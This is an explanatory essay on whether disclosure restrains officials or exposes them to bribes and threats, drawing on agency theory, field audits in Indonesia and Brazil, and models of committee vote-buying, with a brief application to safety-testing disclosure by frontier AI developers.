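# Does Transparency Strengthen Accountability or Enable Extortion? Disclosure in Public Institutions and Frontier AI

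## What transparency, accountability and extortion mean

Transparency, in the study of institutions, means making visible who took a decision, what they decided, why, or with what result. Its defenders expect it to keep officials honest, because people have more reason to act properly when others can see what they do, and those who abuse their position are easier to catch. Its critics point out that people with worse motives can use the same information. Someone who knows which official handles his case knows whom to threaten or bribe. Both happen, and how much of each depends on the institution, which facts become visible and who can see them. The question now also arises in artificial intelligence, where new laws require the companies that train the most capable models to disclose what their safety tests found.

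Two law professors, Engel and Zamir (2024), illustrate both effects with an example in *Is transparency a blessing or a curse?* and then measure them in an experiment. An association's bylaws require members to pay fees, and one official collects the money, checks who has paid and takes action against those who have not. This leaves her well placed to steal some of the money. If the members know who she is, one of them may spot signs of theft and report her to the association's board. But a member who doesn't want to pay also knows who she is, and she may fear that he will falsely accuse her if she takes action against him. If the association keeps her name secret, he cannot accuse her, but neither can an honest member who paid and wonders where the money went.

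Here, "official" means anyone who decides on behalf of others, in government or outside it. Anonymity means concealing who made a decision, or how each person decided, from the people it affects. Engel and Zamir use "anonymity" more loosely, for any case in which a decision is not visible.

Accountability needs a more careful definition, because people use the word for almost anything they like about good government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares it to a dustbin of good intentions and proposes to define it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the association, the official is the actor and the board is the forum. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as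 having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because consequences are possible, even if none follow. Zamir and Engel (2021), in *Sunlight Is the Best Disinfectant – Or Is It?*, use a looser definition, describing accountability roughly as the duty to explain one's decisions, or the expectation of having to. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, calls accountability "soft" when it involves only answers and "hard" when it also involves consequences. If the board can summon the dues collector but cannot remove her, recover the money or get anyone else to do either, she is accountable in the soft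 sense and has little to fear. From here on, "accountability" means the hard kind, since that is the kind that bears on whether disclosure restrains anybody.

Transparency therefore does not produce accountability by itself. Suppose the association posts its accounts and the official's name on the clubhouse door, but has no board, or has a board made up of her friends. Every member can see the shortfall, but nothing happens. Bovens describes open government as a prerequisite for accountability. It may give a forum the facts it needs, but it does not supply the forum. Some experimental evidence supports this. Engel and Zamir cite work by Khadjavi and colleagues (2017) in which visibility stopped an official from embezzling only when combined with enough power to punish. The information can also be useless. Fox calls transparency "opaque" when an institution releases information that does not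 reveal how it actually behaves, as would happen if the notice on the door gave only the year's total.

### Bribes, threats and revenge

Bribery is offering an official a reward for a favourable decision. A member who owes a year's fees might offer the collector a quarter of the sum not to collect the rest. Extortion is threatening harm to obtain a decision or a payment. Retaliation is harming an official after an unwelcome decision. In the association, the member's threat to make a false accusation is extortion, and carrying it out is retaliation.

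Extortion can be committed by officials or against them. *Transparency and Corruption*, an essay on how disclosure can facilitate corrupt deals, uses an example from the television series *The Wire*. A mayor tells his contributors to stop giving to his rival as well, or he will shut them out of his next administration, and he can see who obeyed from the public record of donations. Engel and Zamir also use "extortionary corruption" for an official who threatens a taxpayer with a penalty so that there will be tax money to steal. Concealing an official's name is a remedy for threats from outsiders, which are the threats at issue when people argue for anonymity.

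An official has reason to doubt such a threat. Once she has penalised the member for not paying, hurting her no longer saves him anything and may leave him worse off. A member who cared only about money would let the matter drop, and an official who knew this could ignore him. Engel and Zamir describe two reasons the threat can still be credible. Fees fall due every year, so the member may face the same official again, and harming her now makes next year's threat more convincing. He may also be angry enough to take revenge even if he loses by it. In an earlier bribery experiment by Engel and other colleagues, a sizeable fraction of people who had paid a bribe and got no favour for it reported the official to the authorities, though reporting cost them money too.

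Extortion is hard to measure outside the laboratory because nobody has to carry out a successful threat. The official gives in, the member keeps his money, and no retaliation takes place. A low number of attacks on officials could therefore mean that few people threaten them, or that the threats work.

### The agency problem

The collector's temptation to steal is an instance of what economists call the agency problem. A principal (the members) entrusts a task to an agent (the collector), who knows more about what she is doing than they do and may have interests of her own. According to Zamir and Engel, the difficulty starts because the principal cannot observe the agent's behaviour well enough to make her pay depend on her honesty. The members might gladly pay an honest collector more, but at the end of the year they see only a sum in the bank. If it is too small, they cannot tell from the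 total whether she took some of the money or some members did not pay.

Embezzlement is the simplest form, involving only the principal and the agent. Bribery adds an outsider, and the agent's gain may differ in kind from the principal's loss. For example, an administrator may sell a government contract for cash and leave the public with a worse road. As with embezzlement, this happens because the public cannot watch the administrator closely enough to see the sale.

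This can happen even when the decision-maker is honest. Zamir and Engel draw on behavioural research which finds that people who sincerely mean to serve others still tend towards decisions that suit themselves, often without noticing. This happens more easily when uncertain facts or conflicting policy aims make the right answer unclear, because the decision-maker can then hide an ulterior motive from himself as well as from others. Courts have some protection against this when two equally able and equally motivated parties each argue their own case. A collector meeting a member in arrears lacks that protection because nobody there argues for the association.

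An official's own interests and outside pressure call for different remedies, and much of the disagreement about transparency comes from considering only one of them. Zamir and Engel hold that when the interests of a decision-maker, or of their family and associates, conflict with those of the people affected, anonymity is likely to make the bias worse and the decision-maker should be disqualified. When the people affected might reward or punish the decision-maker, anonymity can help, because nobody can bribe or hurt a person they cannot identify. The dues collector faces both dangers, and disqualifying her would not remove the first, because anyone who handled the money would face the same temptation.

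### What is disclosed, and to whom

An institution can show four things about a decision: who made it, what they did, why they did it, and what resulted. In the association, these are the collector's name, her choice to pursue one member and spare another, her explanation for the difference, and the sum that ends up in the account.

Institutions often disclose some of the four and withhold others. An anonymous jury announces its verdict without revealing the jurors' names. When a committee votes by secret ballot, people know who sits on it but not how each member voted. Under United States procurement rules, companies that fail to win a contract can learn how the agency evaluated their offers and why it chose another. Zamir and Engel suggest preserving that right while keeping the administrators' names confidential, so that bidders would learn the reasons for a decision but not know whom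 to bribe.

Several theorists have distinguished kinds of information that transparency can expose. The economist Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, separates information about an agent's action from information about its consequence. The accounting scholar Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, contrasts openness about results with openness about process, and divides process into procedures and operations. In his example, British universities publish their procedures for marking examinations. The marks that individual examiners gave a script, and how the examination board settled their differences, are operational matters, and Heald thinks that exposing these could make marking more mechanical. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, writes of asking people to make their "actions, reasons, and accomplishments public". That list omits identity,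 presumably because it is obvious, but identity is what an extortionist needs to know first. A briber also needs to know the action, to check that he got what he paid for.

The other choice is who receives the information: the public at large, an overseer with power over the official, or the person whom the decision affects. Zamir and Engel observe that even where an institution promises anonymity, somebody nearly always knows who decided. A journal editor, for example, knows who reviewed a manuscript and can stop using a careless reviewer, while the author sees only the review. Zamir and Engel also collect American cases on anonymous juries, in which courts restricted the jurors' details to different degrees. One federal court withheld them from the public, and another withheld them from the defendant as well. In a Nebraska case, the defendant's lawyer received the information but was ordered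 to tell no one, including his client. Confidential reporting is the general name for disclosure to a regulator or other overseer but not to the public.

Of these audiences, the person affected is the hardest to do without and the most dangerous to include. Engel and Zamir note that supervisors can typically only audit cases at random, whereas a citizen sees firsthand when her own case is mishandled and has a stronger urge to act on it. In the association, that citizen is the member with a receipt for a payment missing from the books. But the member with the strongest motive to threaten the collector is also someone whose case the collector handles. If the collector has to deal with both members under her own name, the association cannot inform one without informing the other.

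Heald calls transparency "effective" only when somebody can get hold of the information, understand it and act on it, and "nominal" otherwise. An institution can comply with every disclosure rule without informing anyone, and it can do this on purpose by releasing more than anyone could read.

### The same terms applied to frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Laws usually define these developers by the computing power used in training and by company revenue. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, for example whether it will help a user break into a computer network. Developers publish a transparency report, often called a "system card", with a new model to describe it and summarise its evaluations. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests the models itself or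 audits the developer's claims about safety. The argument for a legal duty to disclose results rests on the same agency problem. The developer knows far more about its model than the people a failure would hurt, it earns money by releasing the model, and without such a duty it can choose which results to mention.

Legal scholars have already applied the idea to other software. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that the usual reasons for keeping an algorithm private, protecting trade secrets and preventing people from gaming the system, may also be cover for self-serving conduct. It uses this framework to support disclosure in stages, in part, or to selected audiences. The parallel with the dues collector is looser for frontier developers than for an official who decides individual cases, because people can find out which company made a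 model without a disclosure law. Such a law mainly adds information about results and reasons, so any harm from publicity would have to come through that information.

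## The case that disclosure restrains officials

In 1913 Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, proposed publicity as a cure for abuses in banking. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," he wrote, and electric light "the most efficient policeman". The first phrase still comes up in arguments about corruption, including in *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (2017), a Nautilus magazine article that casts doubt on it. Disclosure can act as a disinfectant by leading people to remove a corrupt official, and as a policeman by deterring officials who expect to be caught. Economists have since worked out when such deterrence should succeed, and field researchers have tested both effects on real officials.

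### Why weak evidence still has value

The association's members can judge the collector only by the year's total. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked what a principal in this position gains by observing something besides the total. In his model, an agent dislikes effort and chooses how much of it, *a*, to put into a task. The result, *x*, depends on the effort and on luck. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, so the agent's pay can depend only on *x*. This makes a risk-averse agent bear some of the risk of bad luck, and the resulting contract is strictly worse than the one they could have signed if the principal could see the effort.

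Now suppose that both of them also observe a signal, *y*, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom calls *y* informative if it reveals anything about the agent's effort that *x* does not already reveal. Formally, *y* is uninformative when the probability of observing *x* and *y* together, given the effort, factors into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*, so a principal who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*. Holmstrom proves that adding *y* to a contract based on *x* can make both parties better off if, and only if, *y* is informative. This holds however noisy the signal is, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use.

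A small enough bonus or penalty tied to even a very noisy signal always does more good than harm. This is surprising because the noise makes pay more random, which a risk-averse agent dislikes. But as the amount of pay tied to the signal shrinks, the harm from the added risk falls faster than the gain in incentives.

Holmstrom's own example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. Some breakdowns come from parts he maintains and others from a part he cannot control. If his employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. For the dues collector, the members' receipts could serve as *y*, and even a few would help. If the receipts add up to more than the sum in the bank, theft is more likely, and if they match it, some members probably did not pay.

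Moral hazard is the problem that arises when people's actions affect others who cannot observe those actions. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the theorem as the most robust result in the study of moral hazard, and it has influenced work on executive pay, insurance and regulation. Employers follow it less closely. Chief executives' bonuses often take no account of how other firms in the same industry performed, although that would help to separate effort from luck, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out.

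The theorem justifies less disclosure than its reputation might suggest. Holmstrom notes that it does not establish how valuable a signal is, so a weak signal may not be worth collecting. The theorem also concerns information that reaches the principal and the agent, and the model includes no one else who could use it. A confidential report to the association's board would therefore meet the theorem's conditions as well as a notice on the clubhouse door.

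### When abuse stops paying

Few officials receive a bonus for honesty. What usually restrains them is the prospect of dismissal, prosecution or disgrace, and the economics of that goes back to Gary Becker and George Stigler, who argued in 1974 that the right combination of monitoring and punishment can control corruption. Suppose that the collector can steal an amount *G*. If she does, there is a probability *p* that someone reports her and a penalty follows, which costs her *L*, including any money she has to give back. She can expect to gain *G* − *pL* by stealing and nothing by staying honest. Stealing therefore stops paying when

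pL > G

If an official could take $1,000 and the penalty would cost her $5,000, the chance that she is reported and penalized has to exceed one in five to deter her.

A heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Holmstrom observes in a footnote that even a tiny probability of checking is enough if the check reveals exactly what the agent did and the contract allows high enough penalties. But real penalties have limits. The association can only dismiss the collector and perhaps sue her. To deter her further, the members have to raise the chance of detection, *p*, and disclosure is an easy way to do that because it adds people who might notice.

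Noticing the theft is only one part of *p*. Somebody must also decide to report it and persuade a person with power to act. If each of these three steps happens half the time, *p* is one in eight, which is too low to deter the collector in the example. Disclosure mainly makes the first step more likely. If the board consists of the collector's friends, nobody can persuade it to act, so *p* is zero no matter how much the members can see.

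The condition also assumes that honest officials are never punished. Suppose an honest collector has a probability *q* of suffering the same penalty after a false accusation. She then expects to lose *qL* even if she takes nothing, and theft stops paying only when (*p* − *q*)*L* exceeds *G*. If *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is zero, the expected penalty for stealing is 1,500 dollars and she stays honest. If *q* rises to 15 per cent, honesty saves her only 750 dollars, and she gains by stealing the 1,000. If accusations are equally likely whether or not she steals, they are a form of Holmstrom's uninformative signal and do not deter theft.

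### Officials who expect an audit

Corruption is hard to measure because the people involved hide it, so Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured it by digging up roads. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a gravel road with a government grant of around 8,800 dollars. Before construction began, randomly selected villages learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 per cent.

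When the roads were finished, engineers took ten core samples from each to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The missing money was the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what its road appeared to have cost. Some material always gets lost even in honest construction, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much.

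About 28 per cent of road spending was missing in villages without the audit treatment and about 19 per cent in villages that expected an audit. Across his calculations, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or close to a third of the loss. The estimate is statistically significant when it includes culverts, retaining walls and similar works, but narrowly misses the usual threshold for roads alone. The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only after engineers had taken their measurements.

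Even where an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but it was mostly faulty procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten bids, which rarely proves theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Olken had raised the chance of an audit to 100 per cent, but the chance of punishment remained far lower. The audits worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years and so had the most to lose. Olken estimates that missing spending in their villages fell to about 6 per cent.

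Officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not check. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Only about 30 per cent of all households had such work. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation, though he allows that honest officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

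A later experiment in Brazil changed only the risk of an audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018), a study of Brazil's audit programme that builds on this and similar work, reports that the federal audit office told 120 municipalities in 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised the risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

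### What publication adds

None of this evidence shows that the public needs to know what auditors find. In the villages Olken studied, auditors read their findings aloud at an open meeting, and officials caught with missing funds might have to return them in front of their neighbours. His eight-point estimate therefore combines the effects of auditing and of publishing the findings. The result for village heads near an election suggests that publication mattered, since villagers can only vote against a head for stealing if they hear about it. But Olken randomised the audits and not the election dates, so those heads may have differed from the others in other ways.

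Brazil offers a better way to separate the two. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It posted a summary of each report online and sent it to the media. Some reports came out before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others after. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) uses this difference to compare mayors with equally bad records, based on whether voters had the report before the election. It covers 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again, 205 audited before the vote and 168 after, and measures each record by the number of violations linked to corruption, such as rigged tenders, diverted funds and inflated invoices.

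On average, reports released before the vote lowered re-election rates by 3.6 percentage points, which was well within the margin of error. The effect depended on what the auditors had found. About four in ten eligible mayors normally won re-election, and an early report reduced a mayor's chance by seven percentage points if it found two violations and by almost fourteen if it found three. In municipalities with a local radio station, the loss at two violations grew to eleven points, while mayors with clean reports gained seventeen. Voters had apparently assumed a certain amount of corruption, and they punished mayors who exceeded it and rewarded those who fell below it.

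These estimates are less certain than the use of a lottery suggests. Ferraz and Finan's preferred calculation is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five violations. When those are included, the effect is not significant. The lottery also did not determine which municipalities had radio stations, though the result holds after controlling for differences in education, urbanisation and political competition. And the early reports went to prosecutors as well as to voters. But it is hard to see why the audits would have hurt corrupt mayors more where there was a radio station if voters had never heard about the audits.

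Ferraz and Finan did not measure whether the prospect of losing an election makes mayors steal less. Avis and colleagues came closer. By 2015 the lotteries had selected 1,949 municipalities for audit, some more than once, so the researchers could compare municipalities undergoing a first audit with those that had been audited before. Corruption was 8 per cent lower in the previously audited municipalities. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20 per cent.

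Avis and colleagues find little evidence that publication achieved most of that 8 per cent reduction by helping voters to remove bad mayors. They built a mathematical model of how mayors weigh the risks, fitted it to the data, and attribute 72 per cent of the reduction to mayors' fear of "legal costs". The figure depends on the model, and these costs can include damage to a mayor's reputation, so it doesn't show that the courts alone deterred mayors. But it suggests that the audits would have had much of their effect even if only prosecutors had read them.

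Publication had a separate effect on officials in other places. Where there were local media, each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent. The most likely reason is that mayors heard about their neighbours' audits and decided that they were more likely to be audited themselves than they had thought. This deterrent effect is limited because accurate news can also reassure mayors. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality full information about nearby audits, corruption barely changed overall, since some mayors would have learned that they had been overestimating the risk.

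Governments can also publish information other than audit reports. Ferraz and Finan cite a campaign in Uganda that informed the public about money meant for schools, after which the schools received 13 per cent more of what the government owed them. Avis and colleagues cite public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the prices paid for identical supplies fell by 15 per cent after the government started circulating price information. That happened during a wider crackdown on corruption, so publication may not explain the whole drop. The effect can also wear off. In Puerto Rico, according to the same study, audit reports released shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the reduction had disappeared by later rounds of audits.

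### Visibility in the laboratory

Experiments can hold the audit and the penalty fixed and change only what people see. Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi (2025), in *Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment*, required participants to pay at least a third of their tokens into a common fund in each of twenty rounds. A participant could also offer two tokens to a computer playing a bureaucrat, which sometimes accepted and let them off. In some groups, only the participant whose bribe the computer considered learned what had happened. In others, the whole group learned whether that person had tried to bribe and whether it had worked, but not who it was, and exposure carried no financial penalty.

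Participants chose to bribe 61 per cent of the time when their choice stayed private and 46 per cent when the group found out. They also expected fewer of the others to bribe when choices were disclosed. Corrado and colleagues attribute the drop in bribery to concern for appearances and to people's idea of what is normal in the group. But contributions to the fund did not rise, so the group had no more to share. Because the official was a computer, the experiment could only test people who offer bribes, not whether visibility restrains those who take them.

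Other experiments suggest that shame is not enough to restrain officials. In the work by Khadjavi and colleagues mentioned earlier, visibility reduced embezzlement only when others had enough power to punish. In *Transparency, Wages, and the Separation of Powers*, Azfar and Nelson (2007) gave participants that power by letting them vote their leader out. Corruption fell when corrupt gains were harder to hide, and voters rarely re-elected a leader they knew to be corrupt.

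Disclosure can restrain officials even without a formal penalty. Kartal and Tremewan (2018), in *An offer you can refuse*, studied advisers who could take money from a third party. Each adviser knew which of two policies was right and recommended one to a decision-maker who did not know. Advisers who took the money had to recommend the policy the third party wanted. When advisers had to disclose whether they had accepted, more refused, partly because refusing made their advice more believable. The decision-makers chose better as a result.

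The improvement faded for a reason that fits the deterrence condition. Only a minority of decision-makers distrusted advisers who took the money. Over the rounds, advisers learned that this distrust was less common than they had feared, and more of them took the money. Most earlier experiments had found that disclosing conflicts of interest was useless or harmful. One explanation Kartal and Tremewan cite is that advisers feel freer to give biased advice once they have declared their interest, although their own experiment showed no sign of this.

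Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues found in 2017 that transparency can be counterproductive in the wrong setting. As Nautilus describes their experiment, 274 participants could contribute to a common pool, bribe a leader, or do both, and the leader could punish people who gave too little. Allowing bribes cut contributions by a quarter. Letting everyone see all the contributions, the bribes and the leader's responses raised contributions again if the leader could punish heavily or the pool paid good returns. With a weak leader and poor returns, it had no effect. Under those conditions, showing participants only the leader's own contribution was worse than disclosing nothing. The reason partial disclosure did more harm is unclear, but people who see corruption that nobody can stop may conclude that it is normal and join in.

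In none of these experiments can anyone take revenge on an official for a decision, which is what Engel and Zamir added in theirs.

### Voters who know and do nothing

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020), a meta-analysis of many experiments, raises a serious problem for the view that exposure leads to punishment. Support falls sharply when researchers describe a corrupt candidate in a survey and ask people how they would vote, but the average effect is close to zero when researchers give voters information about real candidates before an election. Survey respondents can condemn a corrupt politician without consequence, while voters in an election may miss the information, doubt it, or think the other candidate is no better.

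An average near zero can hide effects in both directions, as it did in Brazil, where publication helped clean mayors and hurt corrupt ones. But offsetting effects cannot explain weak results in experiments where voters received only bad news. More plausibly, publication changes votes in particular circumstances, such as when the news is worse than people expected and they hear it from a source they already listen to.

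Disclosure may also discourage people from voting. Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015), in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, gave voters in Mexico information about corruption in their municipalities before an election. Support for the incumbents fell, but so did turnout and votes for challengers. Publicity does little to restrain a corrupt mayor if the voters it angers stay at home.

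Formal power can also go unused. *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim's study of the same Brazilian audits, found that senior bureaucrats kept their posts even when auditors had uncovered strong evidence of corruption. Voters do not elect these bureaucrats, so someone else has to dismiss them.

### Who will act on the information

Disclosure restrains officials when the information reaches someone who can impose a penalty, or get others to, and who finds acting on it worth the trouble. Advocates of openness tend to overlook the trouble. Let *c* be the dollar value a member places on avoiding the time and bad feeling involved in reporting a theft, *s* the probability that the report succeeds, and *B* the dollar value of success to him. If he thinks only of himself, he reports when *sB* exceeds *c*. If a theft takes one dollar from each of a thousand members, *B* is one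 dollar, and he will probably leave the reporting to somebody else.

Olken tested this in the same Indonesian villages. Officials there must account for their spending at public meetings, but villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In some villages, Olken handed out 300 or 500 invitations. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

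The overall effect combined very different results for two kinds of theft. In villages with the extra invitations, missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not change. Olken's tentative explanation is that villagers had more to gain personally from exposing missing wages. A worker who shows that officials billed the project for his unpaid labour may get the money himself, whereas a villager who proves that gravel is missing gets a slightly better road, which he shares with some 2,500 other adults. This fits Olken's finding that the effect on wages was smaller where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. Villagers probably did not know more about missing wages, since in separate work Olken found that their suspicions tracked overpriced materials better.

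Villagers also had reason to fear the local elite. In a third group of villages, Olken attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, which people could return in a sealed box. His staff read out a summary at the meeting. Villagers there were no more likely to discuss corruption than in villages with invitations alone, but they were more likely to act on it, such as by demanding money back or replacing a supplier. Olken thinks people who learned how many others agreed with them were readier to side with whoever had raised the complaint. Villagers took such action at only about 3 per cent of all the meetings. The forms reduced missing spending only where schoolchildren carried them home. Where neighbourhood heads gave them out, the local elite could steer them to its own supporters.

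## The case that disclosure exposes officials to threats and bribes

Like the Indonesian villagers who feared their local elite, officials can come under pressure from people who want something from them. When an official's name and decisions are public, a criminal, a company or a government minister knows whom to threaten or bribe and can check afterwards whether it worked. The case against disclosure rests mainly on economic models of how outsiders would use that knowledge. Direct evidence is scarcer and comes from legislatures, courts and elections.

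### Silver or lead

During their first week in office, Colombian judges and other officials fighting the drug trade often received a message asking "Plata o plomo?" ("silver or lead?"), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this offer. Most earlier models had treated political influence as an auction, in which interest groups bid for favours with bribes and campaign contributions. Unlike a bribe, a threat can leave an official who refuses worse off than before.

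Suppose that giving way would cost an official 100, counting both his conscience and the risk of prosecution. A group that can only offer money has to pay him more than 100. If it can also credibly threaten him with harm worth 70, he loses 70 by staying honest, and a bribe of just over 30 is enough. If *c* is the cost of giving way and *h* the threatened harm, the bribe *b* has to satisfy

b > c − h

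A successful threat also costs less than a bribe. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) point out that an outsider who gets what he wants has to pay any bribe he promised but doesn't have to carry out a threat. In their model, a threat and a bribe of equal size affect the decision-maker equally, so the outsider prefers the threat.

Threats also affect who is willing to hold office. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, people choose between public office and a private job that pays according to ability. People apply for the office if it is worth at least as much as they could earn privately, and the recruiters pick the ablest applicant. If the public wage is 200 and nobody tries to influence the official, the post goes to someone who could earn 200 elsewhere. If the group makes its threat of 70, an official who refuses is left with 130. One who gives way gains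 a bribe of 30 but bears the cost of 100, which also leaves him with 130. Nobody who could earn more than 130 elsewhere will then apply. If the group could only offer bribes, the office would still be worth at least 200.

Dal Bó and colleagues predict that where violence is easy to use, corruption will be more common and officials less able, even if the government sets public wages as well as it can. Earlier economists had worried about the opposite problem, that the prospect of bribes would draw able people out of productive work and into government.

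Besides physical harm, Dal Bó and colleagues count lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press, which are common in much safer countries. This leads them to an unusual defence of legal immunity for politicians. Where courts are weak, protecting officials from accusations of corruption can reduce corruption, because people can no longer threaten them with false charges. Immunity also protects guilty officials, so the argument depends on courts being bad at telling them from innocent ones.

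Threats may force officials out with little violence. In June 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla group, demanded that 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors resign, and threatened kidnapping and assassination. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned, so a count of murders would have missed most of the campaign's effect.

A group cannot threaten an official whose name it doesn't know. But voters have to know whom they are electing, so a mayor cannot be anonymous. Anonymity is possible only for posts such as juror, examiner or committee member.

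### Buying a committee for five cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that having a committee decide instead of one person can make corruption cheaper, even though corrupting five people might be expected to cost more than corrupting one. Ernesto Dal Bó also developed the bribe-and-threat model with two co-authors.

Take a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Each member will lose the equivalent of 10 dollars if a certain proposal passes, so without interference all five would vote no. An outsider who wants it to pass makes each of them the same promise. She will pay 11 dollars for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, meaning that the proposal would have failed without it, and one cent for any other yes vote. What a member gains or loses then depends on how many of the other four vote yes:

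| Others voting yes | If he votes no | If he votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Proposal fails: 0 | Proposal fails: +0.01 |
| 2 | Proposal fails: 0 | Proposal passes: −10 + 11 = +1 |
| 3 or 4 | Proposal passes: −10 | Proposal passes: −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

Whatever the others do, he is better off voting yes. Everyone reasons the same way, so all five vote yes. Because the proposal would have passed without any one of them, the outsider owes nobody 11 dollars. She pays five cents, and the members lose 50 dollars between them. A single official who stood to lose 10 dollars would have demanded more than 10.

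Even if the members foresaw this and agreed to vote no, each would gain by breaking the agreement unless they could enforce it. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may exist partly to enforce such agreements. The outsider's promise does need to be believable, so it helps her if people think she is rich. If exactly three members voted yes, all three votes would be decisive and she would owe 33 dollars. The scheme also works with threats. If she threatens 11 dollars' worth of harm for a decisive no vote and trivial harm for any other no vote, every member again does better by voting yes, so she doesn't have to harm anyone.

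The scheme fails under a unanimity rule. If the proposal needs all five votes, every vote is decisive when it passes, so the outsider has to pay just over 50 dollars. But unanimity also gives each member a veto, which would stop most committees from getting much done.

### What a secret vote prevents

The outsider has to see how each member voted to know whom she owes 11 dollars and whom she owes a cent. Dal Bó (2007), the published version of the paper, calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition. If the committee announces only the result, she can base her payments only on that. To be sure of winning, she then has to promise three members just over 10 dollars each, enough to make them prefer that the proposal pass. Secrecy therefore raises the price from five cents to just over 30 dollars.

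That only stops outsiders who have less than about 30 dollars at stake. An outsider who stands to gain 40 dollars from the proposal can still buy its passage, even though the members lose 50.

Some committees publish the count but not the names, and in theory this can make capture almost free again. The outsider picks out one of the five, say Anna. She promises Anna a cent if nobody votes yes or if exactly two people do, and promises each of the others a cent if exactly one person does. Whenever the proposal is about to fail, somebody can now gain by switching:

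- With no yes votes, any member other than Anna gains a cent by voting yes.
- With one yes vote, Anna gains a cent by switching her vote, whichever way she was voting.
- With two, at least one of the yes voters is not Anna, and that person gains a cent by changing to no.

Three yes votes are not stable either, since any of the three could save 10 dollars by voting no. That leaves four or five yes votes, for which the outsider has promised nothing. Dal Bó doubts that many people could use this scheme in practice. Every member would have to know all the offers and reason through them correctly. The scheme can also fail if people vote unpredictably, and it does not work on a committee of three.

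Even a named vote is harmless in Dal Bó's model if the outsider cannot make such elaborate offers. An outsider who simply pays for yes votes, decisive or not, has to give three members 10 dollars each, so seeing the votes saves her nothing. Louis-Sidois and Musolff dispute this in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019). In their model, the outsider doesn't know exactly how much each member dislikes the proposal, and the members coordinate on whichever outcome suits them best.

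In their example, three members each lose some amount between 0 and 1 if the proposal passes. Every amount is equally likely, and each member knows only his own. The outsider wants to be certain of winning. If she bribes only two members, each knows that his vote is needed, so she has to offer each of them 1, the most that anyone could lose, for a total of 2.

Now suppose that she openly offers the same bribe, *b*, to all three. A member who would lose *v* votes yes if *b* is greater than *v* times the chance that his vote is decisive. If members vote yes only when their loss is below some cutoff, *v\**, each vote is decisive with probability 2*v\**(1 − *v\**), the chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes. For some members to go on refusing, the cutoff has to satisfy

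b = v\* · 2v\*(1 − v\*)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 8/27, at *v\** = 2/3. If each bribe is larger than that, members have no stable way to resist, and all three accept. The briber can therefore bribe all three for slightly more than 8/9 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two.

This kind of bribery works only if both the votes and the offers are visible. If the offers are private, members suspect that the outsider has bribed only as many people as she needs, and the price goes back up to 2. If the votes are secret, she can pay only for the result, so she cannot exploit each member's belief that his own vote doesn't matter. Louis-Sidois and Musolff conclude that transparent voting makes committees cheaper to capture, while requiring a larger majority makes them more expensive.

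They illustrate the strategy with Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who bribed jurors at his trial in 1962. According to a former associate, Hoffa approached as many jurors as he could, offered them surprisingly little and kept making offers after one juror reported him. The parallel is imperfect because a federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so a single bribed juror could have prevented a conviction.

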